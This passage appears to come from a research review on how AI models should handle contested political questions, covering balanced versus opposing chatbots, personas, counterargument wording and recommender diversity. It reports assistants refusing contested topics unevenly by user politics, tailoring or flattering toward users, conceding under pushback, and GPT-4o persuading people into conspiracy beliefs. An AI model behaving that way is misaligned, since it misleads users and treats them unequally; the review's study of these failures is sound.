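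In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall writes that Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans preferred the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers most. He contrasts this with research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their political views, even though those chatbots left them less informed. Hall suggests that people may want agreeable answers in the moment but prefer neutral ones when they reflect.

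That may be right, but the studies also compared different things. Participants in the slant study judged finished answers side by side. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people held a conversation about their own opinions and were reported to prefer a sycophantic chatbot to a disagreeable one, which is little evidence of how a balanced one would have done. Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral assistant, but only in conversations about personal problems. An experiment would settle the matter if it gave people live conversations about politics with a balanced, an agreeing and an opposing assistant, and then let them choose one to keep. Until someone runs it, a developer can reasonably expect a balanced assistant to lose less trust than an opposing one, but shouldn't assume that users will pick it over one that agrees with them.

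### Whether every user gets the same neutrality

One balanced answer is little evidence that an assistant is balanced across its conversations with millions of people. Newspaper readers all see the same article, so critics can point to its slant. An assistant writes a new answer for each person, and users don't normally see each other's answers, so a slant across them is harder to spot.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six assistants with scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. Each user revealed that identity and then asked a set question about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism or, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza. Claude refused to engage with most users on the contested topics. It engaged more with conservatives but did not move its answers towards their views. Grok moved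 its answers towards conservatives' views but gave liberals centrist answers.

Declining to discuss politics is therefore also a stance, and an assistant can apply it unevenly. If a conservative gets a full answer about abortion and a liberal gets a polite refusal, the treatment is unequal even if neither response contains a slanted sentence. A refusal also gives no information to someone who asks whether the death penalty should be abolished. The audit found that one product's average political position stayed the same between versions while the way it engaged with users changed, so a developer who tracked only the average would have missed the change.

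Users are unlikely to notice this sort of adjustment. Sun and Wang, quoted in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, found that people often recognise excessive flattery. But when an assistant kept a neutral tone and shifted its position slightly towards theirs, many thought it *more* authentic. Sun and Wang suggest that assistants should signal when they adapt their answers to the user. For political questions, a simpler remedy is to give everyone the same facts and the same range of views. The assistant can still adjust its vocabulary and length to suit the user, and spend more time on arguments the user hasn't met.

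### When the user argues and when the chatbot does

In the designs discussed so far, the assistant does most of the arguing. A designer could also ask the user to argue the other side, as teachers do in classroom debates. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*.

Their labels are easy to misread because "congruent" refers to the user's task. In an *attitude-congruent* dialogue, participants argued for their own opinion and the chatbot argued against it. In an *attitude-incongruent* dialogue, participants argued against their own opinion and the chatbot defended it. One of the questions was whether all US voters should be allowed to vote by mail. A supporter of postal voting would argue for it in the congruent dialogue and against it in the incongruent one, with the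 chatbot taking the opposite side each time.

The experiment involved 527 Americans who identified as Republicans or Democrats. Of these, 469 talked with a chatbot running GPT-5.1, typically for about 16 minutes, and the other 58 wrote an essay for or against their own view. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot was adversarial or collaborative and whether it offered a small bonus for good arguments. Two weeks later, 350 people returned for a second session on a different topic.

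The researchers expected people to learn more from arguing against themselves, as students had in earlier classroom studies. Immediately afterwards, however, people who had faced an opposing chatbot had moved about 0.2 standard deviations further towards the other side's position than people who had argued against themselves. The gap between how favourably they rated people who shared their opinion and people who did not also narrowed more, by a similar amount. The chatbot group moved about 0.43 standard deviations further than people who had written an essay for their own side. They also seemed to soften more towards their opponents than the essay writers did, but that result fell just short of significance (p = 0.058).

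In the incongruent dialogues, the chatbot may have done harm. Participants felt about half a standard deviation less able to see the other side's perspective than people who had written the same kind of argument alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing a knowledgeable chatbot defend what they already believed discouraged people from reconsidering it. A collaborative manner reduced the disadvantage. About 17% of the people assigned to argue against their own opinion did not do so, which probably diluted that group's results.

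The incongruent dialogues may have had a delayed benefit. Participants in these dialogues became slightly better at taking other people's perspectives in general over the two weeks between sessions, while those who had faced an opposing chatbot did not improve further after their first session. But this analysis was unplanned, and only ten essay-writers were available for comparison, so the possible benefit is worth testing but is not yet a reason to choose a design.

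The opposing chatbot changed people's positions on the topic they had discussed but not on three others, and by the second session their ratings of opponents on the new topic showed none of the earlier improvement. They also reported less support for democratic norms than the essay-writers did, but this is hard to interpret because 44% of participants had started with the highest possible score and could only go down.

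Zhu and colleagues did not measure trust in the chatbot, so their study doesn't show whether an opposing chatbot on GPT-5.1 would avoid the loss of trust that Song and colleagues found with GPT-3.5. Their setup does suggest a way to reduce that loss, which is to tell users beforehand that the chatbot is playing a role. They introduced the exercise as a role-playing game in which the chatbot played an outspoken acquaintance at a party, so participants knew it had been given a part. A user who asks an assistant a sincere question and gets an opposing argument has had no such notice, and may reasonably take the argument as the opinion of the assistant or the company.

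### Giving each view its own voice

The main complaint about a single opposing chatbot is that it switches sides when the user does. Song and colleagues propose using several personas instead, which could avoid this problem because each persona keeps its position. For example, one could always defend a higher minimum wage while another always opposes it.

*Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes three ways an assistant could present political viewpoints. In the lightest, the assistant gives its usual answer and then offers further analysis from a persona with a declared political view. In the second, it shows answers from different viewpoints side by side. In the third, users pick a persona from a menu before they start. Hall built a small prototype web application that gives a neutral answer and then offers a choice of ideological ones, but he presents no data on how people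 use it. He worries that few people would accept the offer of further analysis, that side-by-side answers would be tiresome to read, and that people who chose a persona in advance might end up in an echo chamber.

Offering a menu of political personas in the name of user control could bring back selective exposure and give some users less accurate information. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), people could choose a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot to check news headlines. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The left-leaning bot judged true headlines correctly 88% to 91% of the time, compared with 80% to 86% for the right-leaning one, partly because the researchers had restricted them to different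 web sources.

In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao compared conventional search with early conversational search built on language models. People asked more one-sided questions in the conversational version, and the effect was stronger when the system's answers supported their opinion. A persona that agrees with the user may likewise narrow both what they read and what they ask next.

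Showing opposing voices together avoids leaving the choice to the user, and the best evidence for it from users comes from tests on factual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 with help from either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser. Those who followed a debate judged the claims more accurately and were better at judging how confident to be, including people with strong prior beliefs. The debaters relied mostly on evidence rather than other persuasive tactics.

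This doesn't contradict the finding that quoting both sides of a settled question misleads people, because the comparison is different. In experiments of this type, the single adviser usually argues for an assigned answer, which may be wrong, and a second voice exposes errors that would otherwise go unchallenged. An assistant that already has good evidence about the cause of recent warming can present that evidence without a debate. A debate is more useful where the developer can't be confident that one voice would be right.

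*Perspectra*, a research tool unrelated to the structured-debate benchmark of the same name, lets people choose among several expert agents while they develop research ideas. It encouraged more critical thinking than an ordinary group chat with similar agents in a study where each participant used both. Both systems had several agents and the same literature search, so the advantage came from how people could direct the discussion rather than from the number of agents. Adding personas to a chat window may therefore achieve little on its own. Planning research is also very different from politics, where people may dislike an agent before reading its argument.

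Labels also affect how people respond to an argument. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) presented chatbots as speaking for the participant's own party or the other one, and had them either agree or disagree with the participant. Chatbots that defied partisan expectations reduced polarisation. A designer who creates one Republican and one Democratic persona, each repeating its party's usual line, would miss that benefit and might strengthen the stereotypes. A persona such as a Republican small-business owner who favours a higher minimum wage would be more informative, provided such people exist in the survey data. Labels can also confuse people. Of the study's 1,983 participants, 27% did not perceive the chatbot's agreement or disagreement as intended.

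The number of voices on each side can also influence the user. Song and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to conform when several chatbots made similar arguments, so three personas on one side and one on the other could push the user towards the majority view. Two personas on each side suggest an even split, which may also be untrue. The assistant should therefore state the facts and the level of support for each view in its own voice, and leave only the value judgements to the personas.

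On the death penalty, an assistant using several voices would first give the facts about wrongful sentences and deterrence. One persona could then argue that some murders deserve nothing less than death, a second that no court is reliable enough to impose it, and a third that the state should never kill a prisoner, however certain the verdict. This presents three positions more naturally than a paragraph full of "on the other hand", but someone has to write personas that the people they represent would accept. Hall suggests working with political groups, opening a marketplace to outside authors, or basing personas on the published words of well-known figures. Personas from any of these sources need to be checked like any other statement of a view, by asking people who hold it whether they recognise it.

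### Matching the stance to the message

A balanced answer is the sensible default for contested questions. In the one experiment that directly compared balanced, opposing and reinforcing chatbots, the balanced one was trusted most. In a much larger study, instructions to be neutral reduced perceived slant. A balanced answer probably changes fewer minds than an opposing one, but that is a drawback only if the designer wants to change minds, which shouldn't be the aim on a question like the death penalty.

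In the minimum-wage message, the user has already given one side. After correcting the word "just" and describing the evidence, the assistant can offer to make the strongest case against the user's view. If the user accepts, the assistant argues the opposing side with permission, much like the devil's advocate that some groups appoint. Because the user agreed to this, they have less reason to suspect a hidden agenda. None of the experiments tested whether asking first protects trust, but the offer adds only one sentence, and users who only wanted an answer can decline it.

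When a user says "I think climate change is mostly natural", the assistant should give the evidence that humans are the main cause. A balanced answer would wrongly suggest that the evidence is evenly split, and giving each explanation its own persona would strengthen that impression.

In the table, the percentages of people who changed position and the trust scores come from the 83 students in Song and colleagues' experiment.

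| Stance | Belief change | Perceived trust | Known failures | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer | 31% changed position, perhaps no more than after any conversation | 5.49 out of 7; neutral prompting also reduces perceived slant | False balance on settled facts; vagueness; unnoticed drift towards the user's side | Default for contested questions |
| Opposing assistant | 59% changed position; small falls in extremity and certainty in larger experiments | 4.56 out of 7; people tend to call it biased | Argues for falsehoods when the user is right; switches sides; can seem pushy | A challenge the user has asked for, on a contested question |
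| Reinforcing assistant | 33% changed position; one-sided facts make attitudes more extreme | 5.17 out of 7; people tend to call it unbiased | Leaves out evidence against the user's view | Drafting a speech or a case that the user wants to make |
| User argues the other side while the chatbot defends the user's own view | Smaller immediate shift than with an opposing chatbot; possible later gain in perspective-taking | Not measured | The chatbot can strengthen the original opinion; some users don't do the task | Classroom exercises, with a collaborative chatbot or none |
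| Several personas | Better judgement of factual claims than with one adviser; effect on political opinions uncertain | Little direct evidence | Users pick the like-minded voice; caricature; the number of voices can mislead | Value questions with more than two main positions, after a neutral account of the facts |
| Declining to answer | Not measured | Not measured | Leaves the user uninformed; can depend on the user's politics | Withholding the assistant's own verdict while still describing the views |

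## Wording a counterargument

Once a team has chosen a stance, the assistant has to word it. To tell the minimum-wage user that a higher wage does more than destroy jobs, the assistant must decide how to address the user's existing reason, how much evidence to give, how confident and friendly to sound, and how to respond if the user remains unconvinced. Researchers have tested most of these choices, but they usually measured whether people changed their minds and only sometimes trust.

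### Answering an objection or only mentioning it

Persuasion researchers call a message *one-sided* if it gives only the case for its conclusion, and *two-sided* if it also includes the case against. A two-sided message is *refutational* if it answers the opposing arguments and *nonrefutational* if it only mentions them. For example, "A higher minimum wage helps low-paid workers, although some employers may cut jobs" is nonrefutational. Adding a reason to think the cuts will be small would make it refutational.

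Raising an objection tends to make a message more persuasive only if the message also answers it. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) summarises O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, in which messages that answered an objection were more persuasive than one-sided messages (average correlation 0.08, 42 studies), while messages that only mentioned an objection were less persuasive (−0.05, 65 studies). An experiment described in *Testing a model of message sidedness* found the same order of persuasiveness across 17 messages.

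These effects are small. If half of all readers are persuaded and equal numbers read each version, a correlation of 0.08 means that the better version persuades 54% of its readers and the other version persuades 46%.

The meta-analysis also found that, on topics other than advertising, people considered a source more credible if it answered the objection. If the source only mentioned the objection, its credibility did not differ significantly from that of a one-sided source. There is therefore no obvious reason to expect an assistant to lose credibility by raising the strongest point against its own answer, and it may gain some if it answers that point properly.

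Being less persuasive isn't always a fault, though. An answer about the death penalty should set out considerations on both sides without rebutting them, because the assistant has no conclusion to defend. The finding applies to the parts of a reply where the assistant does draw a conclusion. If the minimum-wage user points out that employers buy less of what costs more, the assistant should say how far the point holds and why "just" doesn't follow from it, rather than note the point and change the subject.

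A designer also can't assume that the average result will hold for a particular assistant. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 message design choices, such as whether to tell a story or give plain arguments. The average correlation between a choice and persuasiveness was typically about 0.10. The plausible range for the next study usually included results in both directions, so the wording that is more persuasive on average may be less persuasive in the next case. A small difference between two versions doesn't mean that either has little effect, since both may work well.

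### Dealing with the user's own reason

People usually have reasons for their opinions, and those reasons can make them harder to correct. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, found that corrections worked less well when people had come up with reasons to support the misinformation. An assistant that asks "Why do you think so?" and then gives a general correction may therefore make that correction less effective.

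In the best-known experiments with debunking chatbots, the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people in 2024 to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A chatbot then argued against the theory, addressing what each person had written. Belief in the theory fell by roughly a fifth on average, and the change persisted two months later. Many researchers had thought such beliefs nearly immune to evidence.

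The chatbot in those experiments was polite, patient, well informed and supposedly neutral, and any of this might have explained its success. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these qualities one at a time. Across two experiments, 2,193 Americans each chose a theory and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI.

In one version, the researchers told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them. It did much less to build rapport and find common ground, but rebutted people's claims about as much as in the standard version. Beliefs fell by 11.6 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. Rapport and common ground apparently did little to change people's minds.

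So an assistant should acknowledge a user's reason by engaging with it. "Restaurants on thin margins do have little room to absorb higher pay" shows the minimum-wage user that the assistant has understood the argument, while "I completely understand your concern" could precede a reply to any message. However, the experiments don't show how much the tailoring contributed, because none of the versions gave people general evidence that ignored their reasons.

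### Giving specific evidence

The first of the two experiments, with 1,290 people, compared the standard dialogue with several altered ones:

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
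| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. Without evidence to use, the AI still said that the theory was false, and then used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people who doubted the official account of the September 11 attacks to think of the victims. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, so it may have missed smaller effects.

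Warning participants that the AI would argue with them did not detectably weaken its arguments, so an assistant has little to gain by disguising its disagreement as a neutral summary.

The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and tested whether a conversation was needed. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. Of the 354 people who started the full dialogue, 18 left before giving a final rating, compared with 3 of the 367 who got the single message. A good first reply may therefore achieve most of what a long argument would, with less risk of driving the user away.

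Costello and colleagues also asked participants in the first experiment to explain their reactions. People whose belief had weakened mostly credited the facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Those whose belief hadn't changed often complained that the evidence was thin or the answers shallow, but some said that the AI was biased or that they didn't trust it. Their distrust may have stopped them from listening, or they may have called the AI biased because they disliked its conclusion.

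The dialogues reduced belief by about two points more for each extra point of trust in AI, measured beforehand on a seven-point scale. Among people with fairly low trust, they still reduced it by 10.7 points, so the assistant doesn't need to win a sceptical user's trust before it presents the evidence.

A conspiracy theory is easier to argue against than an opinion about wages, because the facts are mostly on one side. But factual claims also seem to help persuade people in politics. *Just the Facts* cites experiments on national elections in Canada and Poland in which AI canvassers became much less persuasive when researchers stopped them from making factual claims.

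More evidence helps up to a point. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged factual claims and opinions, read an AI's response to each and judged again. Responses with at least two facts, two citations and some statistics moved people about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale than responses with one fact and one citation. In *Just the Facts*, however, shorter conversations with about 18 factual claims worked at least as well as standard ones with 26. One fact is probably too few for a doubtful reader, but an assistant doesn't need to give 26.

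Older research also supports naming the source. Across the 13 studies that O'Keefe pooled, messages that named their source were slightly more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.07, though most cited sources that readers would have respected. Spelling out the steps of an argument correlated a little more strongly with persuasion, at 0.14 across 18 studies.

The most useful fact is one that the user's explanation can't easily explain. Someone who says "I think climate change is mostly natural" may be thinking of the sun. An assistant could say that the upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, whereas a brighter sun should have warmed both. That gives the user something to think about, which another sentence about the scientific consensus might not.

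### A persuasive reply can still be wrong

The same techniques work for falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.7 points when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version produced much the same result.

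People liked the AI more when it misled them in favor of a theory than when it argued against one. They rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information. Trust in AI rose by 0.51 points out of 7 among the people it misled, compared with 0.37 among those who heard the case against the theory. The two groups rated the AI as about equally unbiased. In other experiments, people have tended to call a disagreeing chatbot biased, but these participants had deliberately picked a theory they were unsure about, so they had less to defend.

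A team that picked whichever wording changed more minds, or earned more trust, could therefore end up with a misleading reply.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments helped. With that instruction, the version promoting a theory raised belief in it by just 4.8 points, while the version opposing it still lowered belief by 11.2. Sometimes the model began by defending a theory, listed accurate facts and ended up arguing against it.

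Accuracy alone did not make the promoting AI harmless, because it could still mislead people by choosing true facts selectively and leaving out context. An assistant could do the same by describing only restaurants that closed after a minimum-wage rise. As well as accuracy, the team therefore has to check whether the examples are typical and whether a well-informed opponent would say something important is missing.

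It is also unclear what people learn from being corrected. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month. In each session, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, and discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer. They then judged new items on their own. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average with the chatbot's help, but their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start.

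That is a small study, and each unaided test included only four new items. Spotting a fake picture is also a different skill from weighing an argument about wages. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a user who has accepted a correction could work out the next one alone. An assistant could also explain how researchers reached a finding, for example that they compared employment on both sides of a state border. A reader might use the same idea to assess another claim. None of these experiments tested whether such explanations help.

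### Sounding as sure as the evidence allows

Wu and colleagues also varied how confident the AI sounded. Some responses included hedges such as "I'm not sure", some were plain statements, and others used emphatic words such as "undoubtedly". The plain responses moved people furthest towards the AI's position, by 15.6 points on average, compared with 13.2 for the emphatic ones and 10.6 for the hedged ones. Compared with hedged responses, plain ones also made people more likely to switch sides, but emphatic ones did not.

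People moved away from the AI's position more often when its responses were hedged (22.7% of trials) than when they were plain (17.6%). Perhaps they took the hedges as a sign that the AI was wrong.

An assistant should still admit uncertainty. In the factual half of the experiment, the AI was always right, so its hedges were misleading. The researchers also measured how far people's views shifted, not whether people came to trust the AI the right amount. If economists disagree about job losses, an unhedged sentence that hides the disagreement would be more persuasive than it should be.

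A better approach is to be specific about the uncertainty. "It might possibly affect employment" conveys only the assistant's hesitation. A weight-of-evidence statement such as "Economists split almost evenly on this in one survey" is just as honest and more useful, because it describes how experts are divided. The experiment didn't include such statements, so it is only a reasonable guess that they would avoid the drawbacks of vague hedging.

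The assistant should also make its conclusion easy to find. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study misread which side the AI was on in nearly 10% of trials, even though each response was short and took a definite position. Longer and more careful replies could well be misread more often. In 17 studies that O'Keefe reviewed, messages that stated their conclusion outright were more persuasive on average (a correlation of about 0.10), even among people who had initially opposed that conclusion.

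### Friendliness and flattery

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested whether a warm manner makes disagreement easier to accept, as many designers would expect. In the study, 407 people in the United Kingdom read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated, using the same arguments for every participant.

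Some participants got a warm assistant, which opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. Some got one that explained its points through their job or hobbies. Others got both treatments or neither. The plain assistant, which had neither, reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and personal references alone each made the assistant about seven points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither treatment detectably changed how much people trusted the assistant.

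However, the personal references made answers longer, and once the researchers accounted for length and readability, neither treatment had a significant effect by itself. Participants rated even the plain assistant as fairly warm, so there may have been little room to add warmth. The city was also imaginary, so nobody had an opinion to defend. Someone whose view of the minimum wage has just been attacked may care more about tone.

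Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, used a real topic, self-driving cars. They had 224 people discuss it with one of four versions of GPT-4o, which either complimented them or kept a neutral tone, and either came round to their opinion or kept giving both sides. Participants then rated how authentic the assistant seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Came round to the user's opinion | Kept giving both sides |
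|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Participants found the assistant that both flattered them and agreed with them the least authentic. One compared it to a "yes man" and called it "VERY disingenuous". People who found the assistant less authentic also tended to trust it less, so combining flattery with agreement probably reduces trust somewhat, although the evidence is a correlation between the ratings.

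Compliments also made the assistant seem more like a person, which was associated with higher trust. They seem to have done no harm when the assistant stayed balanced. Thirteen participants welcomed a challenge from an assistant that had first acknowledged their view. One liked that it "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints".

An assistant that gave both sides still irritated people slightly more than one that agreed with them. Participants' scores for annoyance and resistance averaged 2.75 with the balanced assistant and 2.09 with the agreeable one, both low on items scored up to 7. Compliments made no significant difference to these scores, so designers can't count on a friendly tone to remove the annoyance of being contradicted.

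One reason for caution is that people hardly noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary assistant 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral one 4.81. Another is that self-driving cars are a mild subject compared with abortion or immigration. The safest reading of the two experiments is that a courteous reply needs no praise or emojis, and that praise is most likely to backfire when the assistant also concedes.

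### Holding a position when the user pushes back

An assistant can write a good first reply and then abandon it. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people each consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement written by a model. Others debated a chatbot assigned a position, and in some of these debates the chatbot was also given personal details about the participant, such as their occupation and self-description.

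The people barely changed their opinions, but the chatbot moved substantially towards theirs. Both shifted more when the chatbot knew the personal details. Anyone who saw only the final messages might have thought both sides had compromised.

Both sides were most likely to shift after the user told a personal story. This is awkward for designers because such a story deserves a kind response, but one person's experience is rarely strong evidence about a whole economy. The chatbot could have responded kindly without changing its answer.

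Jiang and colleagues report what chatbots do, not what users think of it. Song and colleagues' experiment hints at users' reactions, since students complained that the opposing chatbot had no consistent position. An assistant that gives in also gives the user a reason to doubt everything it said before.

An assistant should be able to change its answer, since users are sometimes right. If the user's latest message offers a new fact or a better source, or points out a flaw in the assistant's reasoning, that is a reason to change the answer, and the assistant should then say what changed and why. Repetition, annoyance and strong feelings are not reasons to change it. Developers can include this rule in the assistant's instructions, but they will need long test conversations to see whether the assistant follows it.

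### A poor reply and a better one

Here is a poor reply to "Raising the minimum wage just destroys jobs, right?":

*Great question! You're absolutely right to be concerned about jobs. That said, some economists might possibly see it a little differently, and there are many perspectives to consider. It's undoubtedly a complex issue!*

The reply contains no false statements, but a user could easily come away thinking that the assistant agreed. A better one would be:

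*It can cost jobs, especially in businesses like restaurants that have little profit to absorb higher pay. But that isn't all it does. When New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants there with others in neighbouring Pennsylvania. They found no sign that the rise had cost jobs, though other economists later disputed this using payroll records. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office studied a much bigger rise, to $15 an hour across the US. It estimated that 1.4 million fewer people would have jobs and 900,000 fewer would live in poverty. The true figures could be well above or below that. Whether such a trade is worth making depends partly on how much weight you give to each group.*

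The two replies differ in each of the choices, and the evidence for some choices is much better than for others.

| Choice | Poor reply | Better reply | What the choice rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's reason | Praises the concern, then mentions disagreement without explaining it | Says where the reason holds, then why "just" goes too far | Direct tests show a small average benefit from answering an objection; tailoring the answer to the user's own reason is an inference |
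| Evidence | None | Two named studies, a rival finding and some figures | Direct tests, though mostly on conspiracy theories |
| Confidence | "Might possibly", then "undoubtedly" | Plain statements, including about what is uncertain | Direct tests of plain, hedged and emphatic wording; being definite about uncertainty is an inference |
| Tone | Compliments and exclamation marks | Courteous, with no praise | Direct tests found that flattery combined with agreement seems less authentic; the effect on trust is indirect |
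| Later turns | Likely to give way, having taken no position | Has a position to keep | Direct evidence that chatbots drift; the benefit to trust of staying consistent is an inference |

The better reply is about four times as long. Someone who wanted a quick answer might prefer only its first two sentences and the last one, with an offer to go through the studies.

Suppose the user replies that their cousin's café closed three months after the last minimum wage rise. The assistant could say that it is sorry about the café, that it would expect small businesses with thin margins to be the ones that struggle, and that this is why the official estimate includes job losses. It would keep its overall answer, whereas a chatbot that drifts would apologise and concede that minimum wages destroy jobs after all. If the user sent a careful new study showing heavy job losses after a small rise, the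 assistant should read it, explain how it compares with earlier research and, if the study holds up, change its answer.

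## Deciding how often and in what order to show other views

Even a good counterargument becomes tiresome if it appears in every reply. Someone discussing the minimum wage with an assistant might send a dozen messages, and the assistant has to decide which replies should raise the other side and where to put it. Researchers have barely studied this in conversation. But news sites and search engines have long had to decide how often to vary what they show people, and several research teams have tested how readers respond.

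### A formula for avoiding repetition

A common method is *maximal marginal relevance*, which the computer scientists Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced in 1998. A program picks articles one at a time, always taking the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \lambda \times \text{relevance} - (1-\lambda) \times \text{similarity to items already chosen}$$

Relevance and similarity both range from 0 to 1, and the program measures an item's similarity to the closest match among those already chosen. The designer sets λ (lambda), also between 0 and 1, and higher values favour relevance over variety.

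Suppose a reader has just finished article A, about restaurants that cut staff after a rise in the minimum wage. Article B describes shops that did the same, so it is highly relevant to what the reader was looking for (0.85) but very similar to A (0.9). Article C reports that low-paid workers quit less often after a rise. It is less relevant (0.6) but hardly resembles A (0.1).

| | Score of B | Score of C | Next article |
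|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50 | 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.46 | B |
| λ = 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.325 | 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39 | C |

The winner changes at a λ of about 0.76, so a small adjustment that readers never see can determine whether the next article repeats the last one or complicates it. *Same, Same, but Different* (Tintarev, Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) describes a news recommender that let users change λ. Its default was 0.75, at which C would narrowly win.

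An assistant could use the same formula on arguments, most simply by counting whatever the user has already said as "already chosen". The minimum-wage user has mentioned job losses, so another example of job losses would score badly, while an argument about pay or staff turnover would score well. Each argument the assistant used would join the list. Eventually nothing new would score well enough to be worth adding, and the assistant could sensibly stop there.

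The formula depends heavily on how the program measures similarity. Tintarev and colleagues gave the most weight to an article's emotional tone and to how confident its author sounded. Their system would treat a satirical article about how a US tax bill would affect dog owners as a different take from an article about low-income families. It would also rate a furious article and a calm one as quite different, even if both opposed the bill. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (Mulder, Inel and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring viewpoints by comparing how articles define a problem, explain its causes, judge it and propose to fix it. An assistant can compare positions more directly, using the list of views that its developers compiled to measure Overton coverage.

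Like the Representation score, the formula doesn't account for whether a claim is true, so before the program ranks anything, the developer has to remove claims that the evidence has refuted.

### Whether readers accept more variety

Tintarev and colleagues asked 15 people to imagine they had just read an article and to choose which of two others to read next. Ten chose the article picked by ordinary relevance ranking, and five chose the more diverse one. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 30% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that people avoid variety. The results hint more strongly that the choice was related to how interesting people had found the first article. Three of the five who had found it dull chose the diverse article, whereas all three who had found it very interesting chose the relevance-ranked one.

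Mulder and colleagues ran a much larger test on Blendle, a Dutch news site. They selected 2,076 users who often followed the site's recommendations and randomly divided them into two groups. For two weeks, both groups saw three recommended opinion pieces below certain articles, chosen for relevance alone (λ = 1) in one group and for variety alone (λ = 0) in the other. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they finished the articles they opened or marked them as favourites.

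The paper describes the two groups' reading behaviour as largely comparable, but readers clicked significantly less often on the varied sets, at 0.25 clicks per set compared with 0.31 for the relevant ones, or about a fifth fewer. Readers may have skipped the varied articles because they were off the point, rather than because they disliked other views. At λ = 0 the program ignores relevance completely, and in an earlier test on the same collection of articles, average relevance fell from 0.58 to 0.27. A λ of 0.7 might have lost fewer clicks, but Mulder and colleagues had time to test only the two extremes.

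In the varied group, readers opened articles with a picture more often than articles without one. Pictures made no significant difference in the other group. So resistance to unfamiliar material may depend partly on how inviting it looks.

People also differ widely from the average. In a 2010 experiment, Sean Munson and Paul Resnick varied how many items in a collection of political opinions agreed with the reader. Some readers, the diversity seekers, preferred a mixture, while challenge avoiders became less satisfied as the share of items they disagreed with rose. Munson and Resnick tried to make disagreement easier to accept by putting the agreeable items first, but this seemed to make the challenge avoiders less satisfied, perhaps because the list felt as if it got worse as they read on. This is a reason to be wary of the common advice to open with agreement and leave opposing views until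 the end.

Munson, Lee and Resnick (2013), in *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget*, tested a browser extension that showed people the political balance of their reading without changing the news they saw. It displayed a small tightrope walker who leaned far over if a person's reading that week came mostly from one side. Compared with a control group, users who saw the figure shifted modestly towards balance, by the equivalent of one or two extra visits a week to opposing sites or five to ten to centrist ones. Participants had volunteered to have their reading tracked, so they were probably more open to balance than most people.

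It is less certain whether varied reading makes people more tolerant. In *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022) gave 151 people in Switzerland a news app for five weeks. Some saw articles from across the political spectrum, some saw articles that matched their politics, and the rest saw the latest articles. People with the varied feed found the app about as useful as people with the matched feed did, and varied recommendations were associated with more tolerance of opposing views, especially among conservatives.

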